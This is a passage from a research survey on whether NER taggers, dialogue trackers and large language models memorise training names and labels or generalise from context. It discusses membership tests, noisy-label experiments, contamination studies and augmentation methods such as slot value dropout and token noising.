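| Qwen2-Audio, speech | 75.7 | 56.6 |
| Whisper recogniser followed by Llama 3.2 1B | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| Speech encoder connected to Llama 3.2 1B | 51.4 | 31.2 |

All four systems did much worse on unseen slot types. With written transcripts, Llama's recall fell from 95.3% to 84.7%, while its precision fell from 83.6% to 54.4%. It still found most of the correct answers but gave many more wrong ones. The result does not show whether the model had memorised values, because Hacioglu and colleagues did not separate new values from old ones within the seen or unseen slot types.

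The slot types are also less clearly defined than in MultiWOZ. GPT-4o labelled the calls without a fixed list of types, so an "unseen" type may sometimes be a new name for a type already in the training data.

*Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025) reports that a model can track spoken requests about a domain for which it had written training dialogues but no recordings. This is useful because recordings are harder to obtain than text. But the written dialogues can contain the same hotels and cities as the spoken test, so success on a new spoken domain does not show that the model can handle new slot values.

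## Evidence that individual training names and labels are stored

A model can score low on new names or phrasings for reasons other than memorising. A more direct test is to look for traces of particular training examples in its output. Researchers compare the model's confidence on names from its training data with its confidence on other names, or train it on wrong labels and check whether it reproduces them.

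### Comparing confidence on training names and other names

A tagger gives every possible tag a probability. Training raises the probability of the labelled tag for each name in the data, so a stored name's tag should get a higher probability than the tag of a similar name that wasn't in the data, even if the model labels both correctly. A membership test uses this difference to try to tell whether a name was in the training set.

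Suppose a model gives three training names probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 of being a person, and three other names 0.98, 0.92 and 0.85. The training name has the higher value in six of the nine possible pairs, a score of 67%. For n names of each kind, with C for the model's confidence, the score is

$$M=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[C(\text{training name}_i)>C(\text{other name}_j)\big]$$

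If the model's confidence has nothing to do with whether a name was in the training data, the score should be about 50%.

In *Unintended Memorization and Timing Attacks in Named Entity Recognition Models*, Ali, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) applied such tests to spaCy's tagger, a small convolutional network in the version they used. They trained it to mark passwords using one sentence that contained a password. After fewer than ten passes through that sentence, the tagger assigned this password higher confidence than any other in a list of 2,000. When they added the sentence to a much larger training set, the tagger still memorised the password within a few passes. Meanwhile, its F1 on ordinary test text kept rising, so a tagger can store a single example without showing the usual signs of overfitting.

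But the tagger had stored more than the exact password. Its confidence was also high for passwords that resembled the one from training in their first letter, last three letters and pattern of capitals and digits, which are features that spaCy uses to represent words. The effect is similar to BioBERT's sensitivity to the single disease name "EA-2". A familiar form can therefore make a name look stored in a membership test unless the comparison names have very similar forms.

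In a more realistic experiment, Ali and colleagues trained the tagger on 785 medical reports and compared items from these with items from 511 other reports in the same collection. The scores ranged from about 60% for identification numbers to 70–80% for locations. The two groups are less likely to differ in kind because they come from the same collection. However, the tagger received each item in its original sentence, so some of its extra confidence may have come from memorising the context. The score for contact details rose when the researchers cut the training examples from 94 to 10, which suggests that a tagger stores individual examples more strongly when it has few of that type.

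These results matter for privacy because organisations use taggers to remove confidential details from documents, and may train the taggers on confidential documents.

### How much the test sentence matters

To test a name outside its original sentence, researchers have to choose a new sentence for it. Xia, Sedova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition*, measured how much this choice affects the score. They used six public taggers that other developers had fine-tuned on CoNLL-2003. They took the names of 1,651 people who appear in both the training data and Wikidata, and of 1,651 other people from Wikidata. GPT-3.5 wrote 400 sentences with a gap for the name, and the researchers put every name into every sentence.

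They chose the best and worst sentence for each tagger using half of the names, then scored those sentences on the other half:

| Tagger | Best sentence | Worst sentence | "My name is X" | Name alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 75.1% | 58.7% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| ALBERT-large | 71.4% | 64.7% | 67.6% | 68.9% |
| BERT-base | 71.8% | 63.3% | 70.3% | 66.1% |
| BERT-large | 69.3% | 64.4% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
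| RoBERTa-base | 70.8% | 59.6% | 70.7% | 65.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 72.8% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 70.3% |

With the same names, the score for ALBERT-base was 75.1% using "Bravo, X, what an impressive performance!" and 58.7% using "Are you going to X's art gallery opening tonight?" Sentences that gave high scores for one half of the names usually did so for the other half, but not for other taggers. The art gallery sentence gave the lowest score of the 400 sentences for ALBERT-base and the highest for BERT-base.

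A score from a single sentence therefore can't show which of two taggers has memorised more. On the first half of the names, BERT-base scored 74.0% with the art gallery sentence and ALBERT-base scored 58.9%. But ALBERT-base scored 74.8% with the "Bravo" sentence, more than BERT-base scored with any sentence, so the choice of sentence reverses the ranking.

Most sentences, however, gave much more similar results. In a longer version of the paper, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that ALBERT-base's scores for people had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points across the 400 sentences. A randomly chosen sentence will usually give a score within a few points of the average, but a researcher who uses only one sentence can't tell whether it is an exception. It is safer to use many sentences and report the average and the spread.

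The longer version also covers places and organisations, with 400 sentences for each. The largest gap was 24.5 points, for places with ALBERT-base. Xia and colleagues then deleted words from the sentences to make the scores more extreme, and some fell well below 50%. With one shortened sentence, ALBERT-large scored 33.7% for places, so it was usually more confident about names outside its training data. Memorising cannot explain this, so some other difference between the two groups of names must affect the score.

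The likely cause is that the names come from different sources. The training names come from 1996 Reuters stories, while the other people are a random sample from more than seven million in Wikidata. People in international news are probably more famous than most people in Wikidata, so their names would have appeared more often in BERT's pretraining text. The two groups may also differ in nationality, which had a large effect on recall when Agarwal and colleagues swapped names in CoNLL-2003. For places and organisations, the other names come from a separate collection of Wikipedia text.

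A score of 70% does not directly measure what a tagger stored during fine-tuning. A tagger fine-tuned on different data would provide a baseline. If it scored 65% on the same names and sentences, only the 5-point difference would be evidence of names stored from CoNLL-2003.

### Training on wrong labels

Testing with random wrong labels removes the need to find comparable names. If a training sentence has a person randomly labelled as a place, neither the name nor the context predicts that label, so a model that reproduces it has almost certainly stored it.

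Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, randomly changed up to half of the labels in CoNLL-2003 and followed BERT through fine-tuning. They describe three phases:

1. **Fitting.** BERT learns general patterns, and its scores on the training data and on separate validation data rise quickly.
2. **Settling.** Both scores level off for several passes through the data. BERT gives the words with wrong labels their true labels instead, so it reproduces fewer of the wrong labels than random guessing would.
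3. **Memorisation.** BERT begins to reproduce the wrong labels, and its score on the validation data falls.

During the settling phase, replacing 30% of the labels with wrong ones lowered F1 on the validation data by only 0.9 points. BERT's loss on the wrong labels was high, so a simple method that divided the training examples into two groups by loss found the wrong labels with an F1 of 94% to 98%.

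RoBERTa and DeBERTa went through the same phases, but a BERT model without pretraining had no settling phase. Pretraining also made BERT less likely to forget examples it had learned. Of the CoNLL-2003 examples that each model learned, BERT later got 3% wrong at least once during training, compared with 10% for BERT without pretraining and 78% for a BiLSTM-CRF. Whether a BiLSTM-CRF has "stored" an example can therefore depend on when training stops.

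Models can memorise individual answers before they learn general patterns. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that models trained on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers, memorised the wrong answers faster than the right ones and only later became good at new problems.

Tänzer and colleagues also tested how many examples BERT needs to learn an entity type. They kept only 5 to 95 of the sentences in CoNLL-2003 that contain places. BERT needed about 25 such sentences before it labelled any places correctly in new text, and its score levelled off at about 100 sentences. In JNLPBA, a biomedical collection, it needed almost 50 before it labelled any of the tested entity type correctly.

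Contrary to their conclusion, BERT did learn from individual examples. Its score for places on the training sentences stayed about as high when there were few such examples, but it did not learn to recognise other places. Its learning of those few examples agrees with the finding by Ali and colleagues that a tagger can store a single password, and it shows why poor results on a rare type do not mean that a model has stored nothing.

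ProtoBERT, the proposed remedy, compares each word's vector with the average vector for each entity type. With 15 training sentences containing places, it scored 40 points higher than BERT on places. With the full training data, it was about as good as BERT on CoNLL-2003 (89.9 against 89.4) and slightly worse on JNLPBA (73.9 against 75.4).

### Real mistakes and random ones

Human annotators might label "Swiss" as a place but are unlikely to do the same with "Grand Prix", so their mistakes aren't random. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) tested whether models respond differently to realistic errors than to random ones. It collected six imperfect sets of labels for the same 5,885 sentences from CoNLL-2003 and used a corrected set as the standard.

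For each set, they also made two artificial versions with a similar amount of error. One changes labels completely at random. The other confuses each pair of types as often as the real annotators did, but chooses the affected words at random. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of BERT, on every version and tested it on clean labels. Its F1 was 94.0 when the training labels were clean.

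| Source of the labels | Error rate | F1, real errors | F1, same confusions at random | F1, fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CoNLL-2003 annotators | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd workers, best answer chosen | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Name lists and databases | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Hand-written rules and other taggers | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
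| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

Fully random errors did little damage even when they affected almost half of the names. Real errors did far more damage, and in five of the six cases they were also worse than random errors that confused the same labels.

Merdjanovska and colleagues then trained a model for 100 passes and compared its output on the training sentences with the wrong and the corrected labels. With artificial errors, the output at first matched the corrected labels better, as in the experiments with BERT, but with real errors it matched the wrong labels better from the start. They conclude that models memorise real errors immediately.

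Models that quickly reproduce real label errors may not be memorising them, because real errors often follow a rule. In several of the label sets, annotators or programs had labelled organisations as places, and the trained models made the same mistake in new text. When more than 30% of the labels were wrong, F1 also fell on names that did not occur in the training data. A mistaken rule would cause this, but a stored label for one name normally would not. Quick reproduction of real errors is therefore weaker evidence of stored examples than the later reproduction of random errors.

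It also means that early stopping helps less than the settling phase suggests. Even when the researchers used the test labels to choose the best stopping point, the average F1 across all label sets rose only from 77.2 to 77.8. Removing every sentence with a wrong label raised it to 86.0.

Labels from large language models cause the same problem. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) found that taggers trained on such labels scored within about 3 F1 points of the language model itself. On OntoNotes, the language model scored 66.2 and the tagger trained on its labels 65.5, compared with 82.0 for a tagger trained on clean labels. They also point out that wrong labels are hard to detect from a tagger's confidence once it has learned them. The simple detection method that worked well on random errors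 may therefore miss many real ones.

### Storing a name and relying on it

A model can store a name without using it to choose a label. The membership score can't show whether this is happening, because it measures only which name gets higher confidence, not by how much. If a tagger gave the correct label a probability of 0.9991 for every training name and 0.9990 for every other name, the membership score would be 100%, even though the tagger labelled every name correctly and the difference had no practical effect.

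The same distinction applies to dialogue systems. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MultiWOZ and had it generate lists of slots and values without a conversation as input. Among the outputs that looked most likely to come from training, up to 67% of the values and 26% of the complete lists occurred in the training data. Some matches could be chance, since a short list such as a train on Friday for two people is likely to match some training dialogue. But names such as "yippee noodle bar" are hard to guess, so the model had evidently stored some values. The extraction doesn't show that the model would use these values when a user asked for something else; the tracker that answered "Cambridge" to a request for New York is better evidence of that.

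Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured separately whether a model stores labels from its pretraining data and whether it relies on them when performing a task. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled examples from text classification tasks, including half of the test examples. To measure storage, they had the pretrained model fill in hidden labels and compared its accuracy on the test examples included in pretraining with its accuracy on those left out. To measure reliance, they made the same comparison after fine-tuning BERT for the task.

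In one case with film reviews, the difference was 15 points on the measure of storing but less than 1 point on the measure of relying. When the reviews and their labels appeared 200 times in the pretraining data, the differences were 60 and almost 40 points, respectively. The measure of storing can also miss something, since the benefit after fine-tuning was larger than the amount BERT seemed to have stored when the reviews came early in pretraining.

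A model can even store wrong answers without losing the general rule. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned to give the wrong answers in their training data, such as 7143 for 3012 + 2473, and still got nearly all new problems right. Names are a harder case because the same name can have a different type in a new sentence, whereas a sum always has the same answer.

A direct test for NER would compare two taggers trained on the same data, except that only the first tagger's data would include a particular name, such as Gonzales labelled as a person. If the first tagger were more confident than the second about "My name is Gonzales", it would have stored something about the name. Both taggers would then be tested on "Gonzales is a small city in Ascension Parish, Louisiana". If only the first labelled Gonzales as a person, it would be relying on the stored label despite the context.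 If both labelled it as a place, the first would have stored the name without relying on it in that sentence.

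## Whether large language models recognise names or recall them

Researchers can train a small tagger with and without a particular name, but they can rarely do this with a large language model. They usually cannot check whether the name was in its pretraining text, because most developers do not publish that text. Without that check, they cannot reliably separate seen names from unseen ones. In the Sanskrit test by Sarkar and colleagues, for example, Gemini found 55.6% to 67.2% of the "unseen" names, but its pretraining text may well have included the whole epic.

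Instead of using the split, researchers can estimate from a model's probabilities which names it has memorised, count names in the few public training collections, or invent names that are unlikely to have occurred anywhere.

### Estimating which names a model has memorised

Epure and Hennequin (2022), in *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition*, used the first approach on a medium-sized GPT-2. An autoregressive model like GPT-2 predicts each piece of a text from the pieces before it. If it gives the pieces of a name high probabilities, the name was probably in its training text. They measure this in two ways:

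$$E_{\text{word}}=\prod_{w}p(\text{last piece of }w\mid\text{pieces before it})$$

$$E_{\text{trans}}=\min_{w}\,p(\text{first piece of }w\mid\text{pieces before it})$$

The first formula multiplies one value for each word in the name, and a word that GPT-2 does not split has a value of 1. The second gives the probability of the least likely transition from one word to the next. "Great Britain" is two common words, so its word score would be 1, and its transition score would be the probability of "Britain" after "Great". For CoNLL-2003, Epure and Hennequin counted names with a word score of at least 0.8 as memorised and those with at most 0.0001 as unmemorised, and left out the names in between.

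They then tested whether GPT-2 could type a name without a sentence around it or any fine-tuning. The model scored statements such as "Cinderella is a city" and "Cinderella is a character", and the most probable statement gave the type. These are the F1 scores, averaged over types:

| Names from | Score used to form the groups | Memorised | Unmemorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | Word | 81 | 62 |
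| MIT Movie (film searches) | Transition | 73 | 69 |
| DBpedia (facts from Wikipedia) | Word | 78 | 58 |
| DBpedia (facts from Wikipedia) | Transition | 77 | 70 |

The gap is larger when the groups differ in the familiarity of their words than in the familiarity of the combination. Epure and Hennequin conclude that familiar words in a name help GPT-2 more than prior exposure to the exact name. The DBpedia results are better evidence because both measures were applied to the same source. In the CoNLL-2003 data, F1 for places fell from 74 to 37, but only 80 of the 988 unmemorised names are places, so mistaking a modest number of people and organisations for places would be enough to lower precision sharply.

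However, a high word score does not prove that a name was in the training text. GPT-2 could predict the end of an unfamiliar surname because many surnames end that way. The measure therefore does not separate memorised names from names that follow common patterns, and either property would make a name easier to assign to an entity type.

Epure and Hennequin also tested NER in full sentences. They gave GPT-2 sixteen examples in the prompt and had it extract names of one type at a time from WNUT-2017, the collection of tweets and online comments. They then replaced the names in the test sentences, either with well-known ones such as "Netflix" or with random strings such as "xgwqicng". These are the F1 scores:

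| Type | Original names | Well-known names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 68 | 81 | 63 |
| Place | 67 | 81 | 61 |
| Corporation | 66 | 82 | 51 |
| Group | 57 | 68 | 65 |
| Product | 45 | 53 | 44 |
| Creative work | 63 | 75 | 55 |

They conclude that GPT-2 relies more on the name than on the context. Well-known names raised every score by 8 to 16 points, but part of this gain may come from their length, since all fifteen replacement names for people are single words like "Mary", which are easy to copy exactly.

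The scores with random strings are surprisingly high, but these strings are easy to spot, as they were in the permutation experiments on ACE2005. About two-thirds of the test sentences contained a name of the requested type, so GPT-2 could score well by copying the most unusual word.

### Replacing the labels with symbols

Zhan and colleagues tested whether newer models had memorised which label goes with which name. They ran their eight open models, from the LLaMA, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families, on two versions of the CoNLL-2003 data. The original version's sentences and labels may have been in the models' pretraining text. The corrected version, CleanCoNLL, is unlikely to have been online in finished form, because users have to rebuild it on their own computers with a script.

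In one experiment, eight models were given five labelled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. All eight scored far lower than after fine-tuning, on both versions. A model that could recite the published labels should have done well without fine-tuning, so this is reasonable evidence against recitation. But the low scores are little evidence of whether the models know the names. Five examples cannot teach a model all the dataset's conventions, such as labelling a city as an organisation when it stands for a sports team, so a model that knows every name in the test set could still lose many points.

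The other experiment replaced the labels with letters. Organisations became A, people B, places C and miscellaneous names D, so the correct output for one sentence marks "Havel" and "Albright" as B and "Czech" as D. In one version the instructions explained each letter. In the other they did not, and the models had to learn the meanings from the training examples. After fine-tuning, the average changes in F1 across the eight models were tiny:

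| Data | Letters with explanations | Letters only |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | −0.17 | +0.01 |
| CleanCoNLL | −0.04 | +0.02 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models recognise entities and do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels. The experiment cannot support this, because a model that did nothing but memorise would get the same result. Let f be a lookup table that gives each name x its label from training, y the correct label, and π the rule that turns labels into letters. After training on the letters, the table gives π(f(x)), and the correct answer is π(y). Since no two labels share a letter,

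$$\pi(f(x))=\pi(y)\iff f(x)=y$$

The table is right on exactly the same names as before.

The result shows that the models did not need informative label names such as "LOC". It is only weak evidence that they were not reciting leaked labels, since a fine-tuned model could recall "LOC" and learn to write "C" instead. The experiment also kept the same names and sentences, so it does not separate knowledge of names from use of context. It does not address memorisation during fine-tuning either.

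A more informative experiment would keep the labels and change the names. For example, the researchers could test the same fine-tuned models on the sentences with misleading names that Ghaddar and colleagues collected, or on sentences with invented names. A model that only recalled memorised names and their labels would fail both tests.

### What the models get wrong

The errors that Zhan and colleagues analysed suggest that knowledge of names matters more than their conclusion implies. They compared the fine-tuned LLaMA3.1-8B with BERT-MRC, a BERT model that finds names by answering a question about each type. These are the shares of each model's errors on CoNLL-2003:

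| Error | BERT-MRC | LLaMA3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a name | 45.5% | 13.7% |
| Right boundaries, wrong type | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| Marked words that overlap no name | 11.1% | 25.2% |

The percentages are not error rates, but the two models probably made similar numbers of errors, since their F1 scores are close (93.04 and 93.85). LLaMA therefore seems to miss far fewer names than BERT-MRC and to mark more words that the annotators did not count as names.

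Zhan and colleagues attribute both tendencies to what LLaMA learned in pretraining. LLaMA found the rugby player in "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta", whom BERT-MRC missed, and they credit LLaMA's wide knowledge of the world for this. LLaMA also labelled "Permian" as a place in a sentence about "Permian cash prices", although the correct label under the annotation rules was "miscellaneous". They suggest that LLaMA relied on the word's association with the region instead of the rules.

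If these explanations are right, the models do use remembered names, sometimes against their training labels, but neither example proves it. "Marcello" is a common Italian first name, so LLaMA could have recognised the player from the form of his name. A model that knows nothing about the region could also make the "Permian" mistake, because the phrase has the same form as "Chicago cash prices".

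The results on biomedical text also fit the idea that pretrained knowledge helps. On GENIA, the best of the eight language models scored 4 points lower than BERT-MRC, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to a lack of biomedical knowledge. The difficulty of marking names inside other names probably doesn't explain the gap, because ACE2005 also contains such names and the best language model beat BERT-MRC there by 1 point.

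### Famous names and matched controls

A design from a related task separates knowledge of a particular person from the form of the person's name. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested whether language models fill in facts about people from memory when they should use only the text. Wang and Song gave each of 995 public figures up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single edit, and an unrelated made-up name suited to the same region and gender. They put every name in a set into the same short text and asked the model to state the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender, or answer that the text did not say.

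For a given text, the effect of memory is

$$S=P(\text{remembered fact}\mid\text{famous name})-P(\text{remembered fact}\mid\text{control name})$$

Some texts contradicted the facts, for instance by describing the person as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised 93% to 99% of the public figures, but none ever gave the remembered fact when the text contradicted it.

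For other texts, which gave no relevant information, Claude and Gemini correctly answered that the occupation, age and country could not be determined. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for made-up ones, the age bracket 14.9 points more often and the country 6.8 points more often. Given "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", it answered that she worked in entertainment. Offering a bonus for specific answers raised the effect on occupation to 29.3 points. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed the effect.

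Names that shared only a first name or surname with the famous person had no effect, so GPT-5.6 Luna must have been responding to the full name. Wang and Song also report no effect for public figures the model did not recognise, but there were only 14 of these. If the true rate were 17%, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the 14 showed the effect. A model's answers about which names it knows are also unreliable. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini answered that they recognised 14% to 20% of the made-up names.

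These results do not carry over directly to NER. Wang and Song count any use of outside knowledge as an error, but a model needs such knowledge to label "James won the league". An NER test would therefore need texts that contradict what the model learned in training, such as "Sheryl Crow is a small town on the river", together with the same sentence about "Sheryl Tolbeck", an unknown name that also looks like a person's. A model that labelled only Sheryl Crow as a person would be relying on its knowledge of the singer, while one that labelled both as people would be relying on the form of the name. The sentences collected by Ghaddar and colleagues do not separate these two explanations.

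Models might also follow the context less reliably in such a test. Wang and Song told the models to use only the text, and their contradictions were often explicit. Pham and colleagues give an example in which a language model failed to recognise "Italys" as a woman's name, even though the pronoun "she" in the text was a clear clue. This is a single case, and it involves resemblance to a known name rather than knowledge of a person.

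### Familiar names with changed facts

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models understand a text better when they already know the people and places in it. They wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics. They then made ten versions of each text, replacing the real names, numbers and dates with invented ones, so that one question is about "the liberation of Velanthor". They searched the web to check that the invented names did not exist.

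All nine models were less accurate on the invented versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. Familiar content therefore helps, but this comparison does not show whether the names or the numbers are responsible. For three models, the researchers changed the names and numbers separately, using questions whose answers stayed the same. Changing only the names lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 3.8 points. The other two models lost 1.3 and 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

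To test whether the models were reciting facts from memory, Tighidet and colleagues looked for wrong answers that would have been right for the original text. These were rare when everything was changed, but an invented name is unlikely to prompt a model to recall the real fact. A further test of four models is more relevant because it kept the familiar names and changed only the numbers and dates. Such answers were still rare, with a "shortcut rate" of 1.95% to 3.22%.

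This rate is an average over all questions, with a question the model never got wrong counted as zero, so it is not the share of wrong answers that came from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 2.84% on 300 questions with ten versions each, and gave 307 wrong answers. The definition of the rate implies that between 9 and 85 of these repeated the original fact, which is 3% to 28% of its errors and at most 2.8% of all 3,000 answers. The models therefore seldom repeated an old fact when the text gave a new one, as in the study by Wang and Song, but memory could still account for a substantial share of the errors.

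Tighidet and colleagues also counted how often names appeared in OLMo's training data, which its developers publish. If familiarity with names caused the losses, OLMo-3-7B-Think should have lost more on texts whose names were common in training. The correlation was −0.10, not statistically different from zero. This is weak evidence against an effect of exposure, because all the texts are about famous topics and the counts were averaged over all the names in a text.

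*MemoReason* would be fairly easy to turn into an NER test, since the names in its texts are already marked with their types. Researchers could ask a model to find and type the names in the original texts and in the versions where only the names are invented. The difference in recall would measure how much familiarity helps. But every invented name has the same type as the one it replaces, so this test would not show whether familiarity also causes errors. Testing that would require some texts that use a familiar name in a new role, such as a village called Toyota, with enough context to make the role clear.

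### Replaced names in medical and personal records

A study of privacy software is closer to NER, because the models had to find names and other identifiers in a text. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) replaced names, dates, places and other personal details with realistic alternatives of the same kind, so that "Anna S." might become "Maria S." Eleven detection systems, nine of them prompted language models, then processed both versions. Together they found 75.9% of the original details and 74.7% of the replacements. The change for individual systems ranged from a loss of 4.0 points for DeepSeek V2-Lite to a gain of 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

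Bao and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which replacing details reduced performance much more. A CRF trained on original patient records had a recall of 97.8% on other original records and 81.6% on records with replaced details. The CRF may have learned from the details in its training data, whereas the language models had no such training for the task. The two studies also used different records and methods of replacement.

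The small drop in the newer study does not show that language models perform well without familiar names, because the replacements were plausible names that could be as familiar to a model as the originals. More than half of the results come from Spanish medical reports in which the personal details were already synthetic, so the study largely compares one set of made-up details with another. The researchers were also testing their own company's product. A stricter test would use invented names of unfamiliar form and report results for names separately from those for other details.

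### Recognisers that accept any type of name

GLiNER is a smaller alternative to a large language model. It is a zero-shot recogniser, meaning it takes a text and a list of types in ordinary words, such as "politician" or "medicine", and marks the matching names without needing tagged examples of those types. *The Million-Label NER*, a 2026 paper on a recent version, reports an F1 of 61.6 to 66.5 on CoNLL-2003, depending on model size, and 31.4 to 33.3 on OntoNotes. *GLiNER2* (2025) tests a related model on five specialised fields, including politics, music and science.

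These scores measure how well the models handle new datasets and fields, not new names. They are much lower than the scores of fine-tuned models, but unfamiliar names may not be the reason, since a zero-shot model also has no examples of the annotators' conventions.

Even the types may not be new. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity*, trained GLiNER on five large datasets that other researchers had generated automatically, some of them with GPT-3.5. In some cases, more than 80% of the types in the test data also occurred in training, and the models generally did better on these types than on new ones. To measure the overlap, Golde and colleagues compare each test type with the training types, counting a training type once for every mention it has. They sort the similarities from highest to lowest and average the top 1,000, with less weight for those further down:

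$$\text{Familiarity}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{1000}s_k/k}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000}1/k}$$

Here s<sub>k</sub> is the k-th highest similarity, between 0 and 1. The dataset with the lowest familiarity, 0.56, led to an average F1 of 28.7, and the one with the highest, 0.90, led to 58.5. The datasets also differ in how completely their names are marked, so familiarity probably does not explain the whole difference.

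The same problem could affect names, and the measure would not reveal it. "Politician" could be a very familiar type whether or not a given politician's name was in the training data. GLiNER would be easier to test for this than most large language models, because researchers can search its training datasets for each test name. They could then compare how well it recognises names from those datasets and invented names of similar form in the same sentences. The comparison needs invented names because a real name missing from the datasets could still be familiar from the pretraining text of the model that GLiNER builds on.

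## Trials of changes to the training data

People who train their own tagger or dialogue tracker can choose what it learns from, which they can rarely do with a large language model. Several methods alter the training sentences so that names become a less reliable cue and the model has to use the rest of the sentence. Here are four of them applied to a request for flights:

| Method | Training sentence |
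|---|---|
| None | flights from Seattle to San Diego |
| Replacement | flights from Denver to New Orleans |
| Masking | flights from ___ to ___ ___ |
| Slot value dropout | flights from Seattle to San ___ |
| Delexicalisation | flights from CITY to CITY |

Replacement swaps each name for another of the same type. Masking replaces every name with the same blank. Slot value dropout blanks each word of a value with a fixed probability, choosing afresh each time the model processes the sentence, so the input sometimes includes the city and sometimes doesn't. Delexicalisation replaces each value with a placeholder for its type. Origin and destination cities need the same placeholder, because separate ones would reveal the label. The labels stay the same in every version.

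The earlier example with "Putin" shows why this might work. The name's weight left so little error that the weights of the context phrases almost stopped growing. If training hides the name with probability d, the average update to a phrase's weight becomes

$$\Delta w_{\text{context}}=\eta\,\big[(1-d)(1-p_{\text{both}})+d\,(1-p_{\text{context}})\big]$$

Here p<sub>both</sub> is the probability of the right answer given the name and the phrase, and p<sub>context</sub> is the probability given the phrase alone. In the example these had reached 0.993 and 0.73. Without dropout the update is 0.007η, and with a dropout rate of 30% it is about 0.086η, or 12 times as large.

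The calculation does not account for the blank, which can become a cue. Blanks occur only where there was a value, so a model can learn that a blank marks a value without learning from the surrounding words. It still needs those words to distinguish an origin from a destination.

### Blanking values in dialogue trackers

Chao and Lane (2019), in *BERT-DST*, used slot value dropout to train a tracker based on BERT. Xu and Sarikaya had proposed the method in 2014 because slot-filling models learned too little from context when some values were frequent. The tests used Sim-M and Sim-R, two small collections of simulated conversations about films and restaurants that people had reworded. Every film title in the Sim-M test set is new. These are the joint goal accuracies:

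| Version of BERT-DST | Sim-M | Sim-M with dropout | Sim-R | Sim-R with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate BERT for each slot | 71.6% | 76.3% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| One BERT for all slots | 72.3% | 80.1% | 88.6% | 89.6% |

Dropout added 5 to 8 points on Sim-M and at most 1 point on Sim-R. Accuracy rose mainly for film titles and restaurant names, the slots with many new values. Chao and Lane also tried several dropout rates and found that higher rates could help on Sim-M, but even a well-chosen rate helped only slightly on Sim-R.

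These results can't show whether dropout makes a tracker worse at familiar values. Sim-M's test set has no familiar film titles, and on Sim-R a gain on new restaurant names could hide a small loss on familiar ones.

Heck and colleagues, who developed TripPy-R, found that slot value dropout helped on Sim-M but not on their other datasets. They suspected that the problem was the blank it puts in place of a value, which appears in training but never in real requests. Their alternative, token noising, uses a random word or word piece from the most common fifth of the model's vocabulary instead, as in "flights from Seattle to San because". This also gives the model more varied examples than a single blank does.

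TripPy-R scored 95.6% on Sim-M with token noising and 88.6% without it. The difference was at most half a point on Sim-R and about 1 point on MultiWOZ. Noising also practically eliminated the error in which trackers recorded the film title "last christmas" as a date. The title still looks like a date, so the tracker had probably learned to give more weight to the words around it.

Heck and colleagues also tried hiding values only in the system's messages. This raised accuracy by 6 points on the test set with mixed-up names but made little difference on the ordinary test set. On the set with invented but sensible values, accuracy rose only from 42.2% to 43.0%. In *TripPy*, Heck, van Niekerk and colleagues (2020) had found a similarly small effect on MultiWOZ, from 54.1% to 54.3%. The tracker got better at detecting when a user had accepted the system's suggestion, but worse in some other cases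 because it had less information. Hiding values therefore seems to help mainly when they would mislead the tracker.

### What masking takes away

Masking every name would keep a model from learning what names look like. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with random strings, recall on unseen strings fell by 32 points when the strings had no regular form, although part of that drop had other causes. A model trained only on masked names would similarly have to recognise "Saratov" or "Baker Street" from context and whatever it had learned about names in pretraining.

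Masking the name also makes a sentence such as "___ won the league" a poor training example, because the context fits more than one entity type. The model can learn only how often each type occurs in such sentences, so it will mislabel names of the less common types.

By the rough formula from Agarwal's thesis and the numbers used earlier, perfect use of constraining contexts would add only 4 points. Masking would cancel that gain if it also reduced the share of other names that the model could label from 50% to 43%. This is a reason to hide names only some of the time. Heck and colleagues used a noising rate of 30% on the small datasets and 10% on MultiWOZ.

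### Placeholders in real requests

A model trained on placeholders can also use them after training, if the system puts them into the user's request before labelling it. The usual way is to look for known values in a list, which fails for any value that is not listed. Ray, Shen and Jin (2019), in *Iterative Delexicalization for Improved Spoken Language Understanding*, designed a way to find the others with recurrent neural networks:

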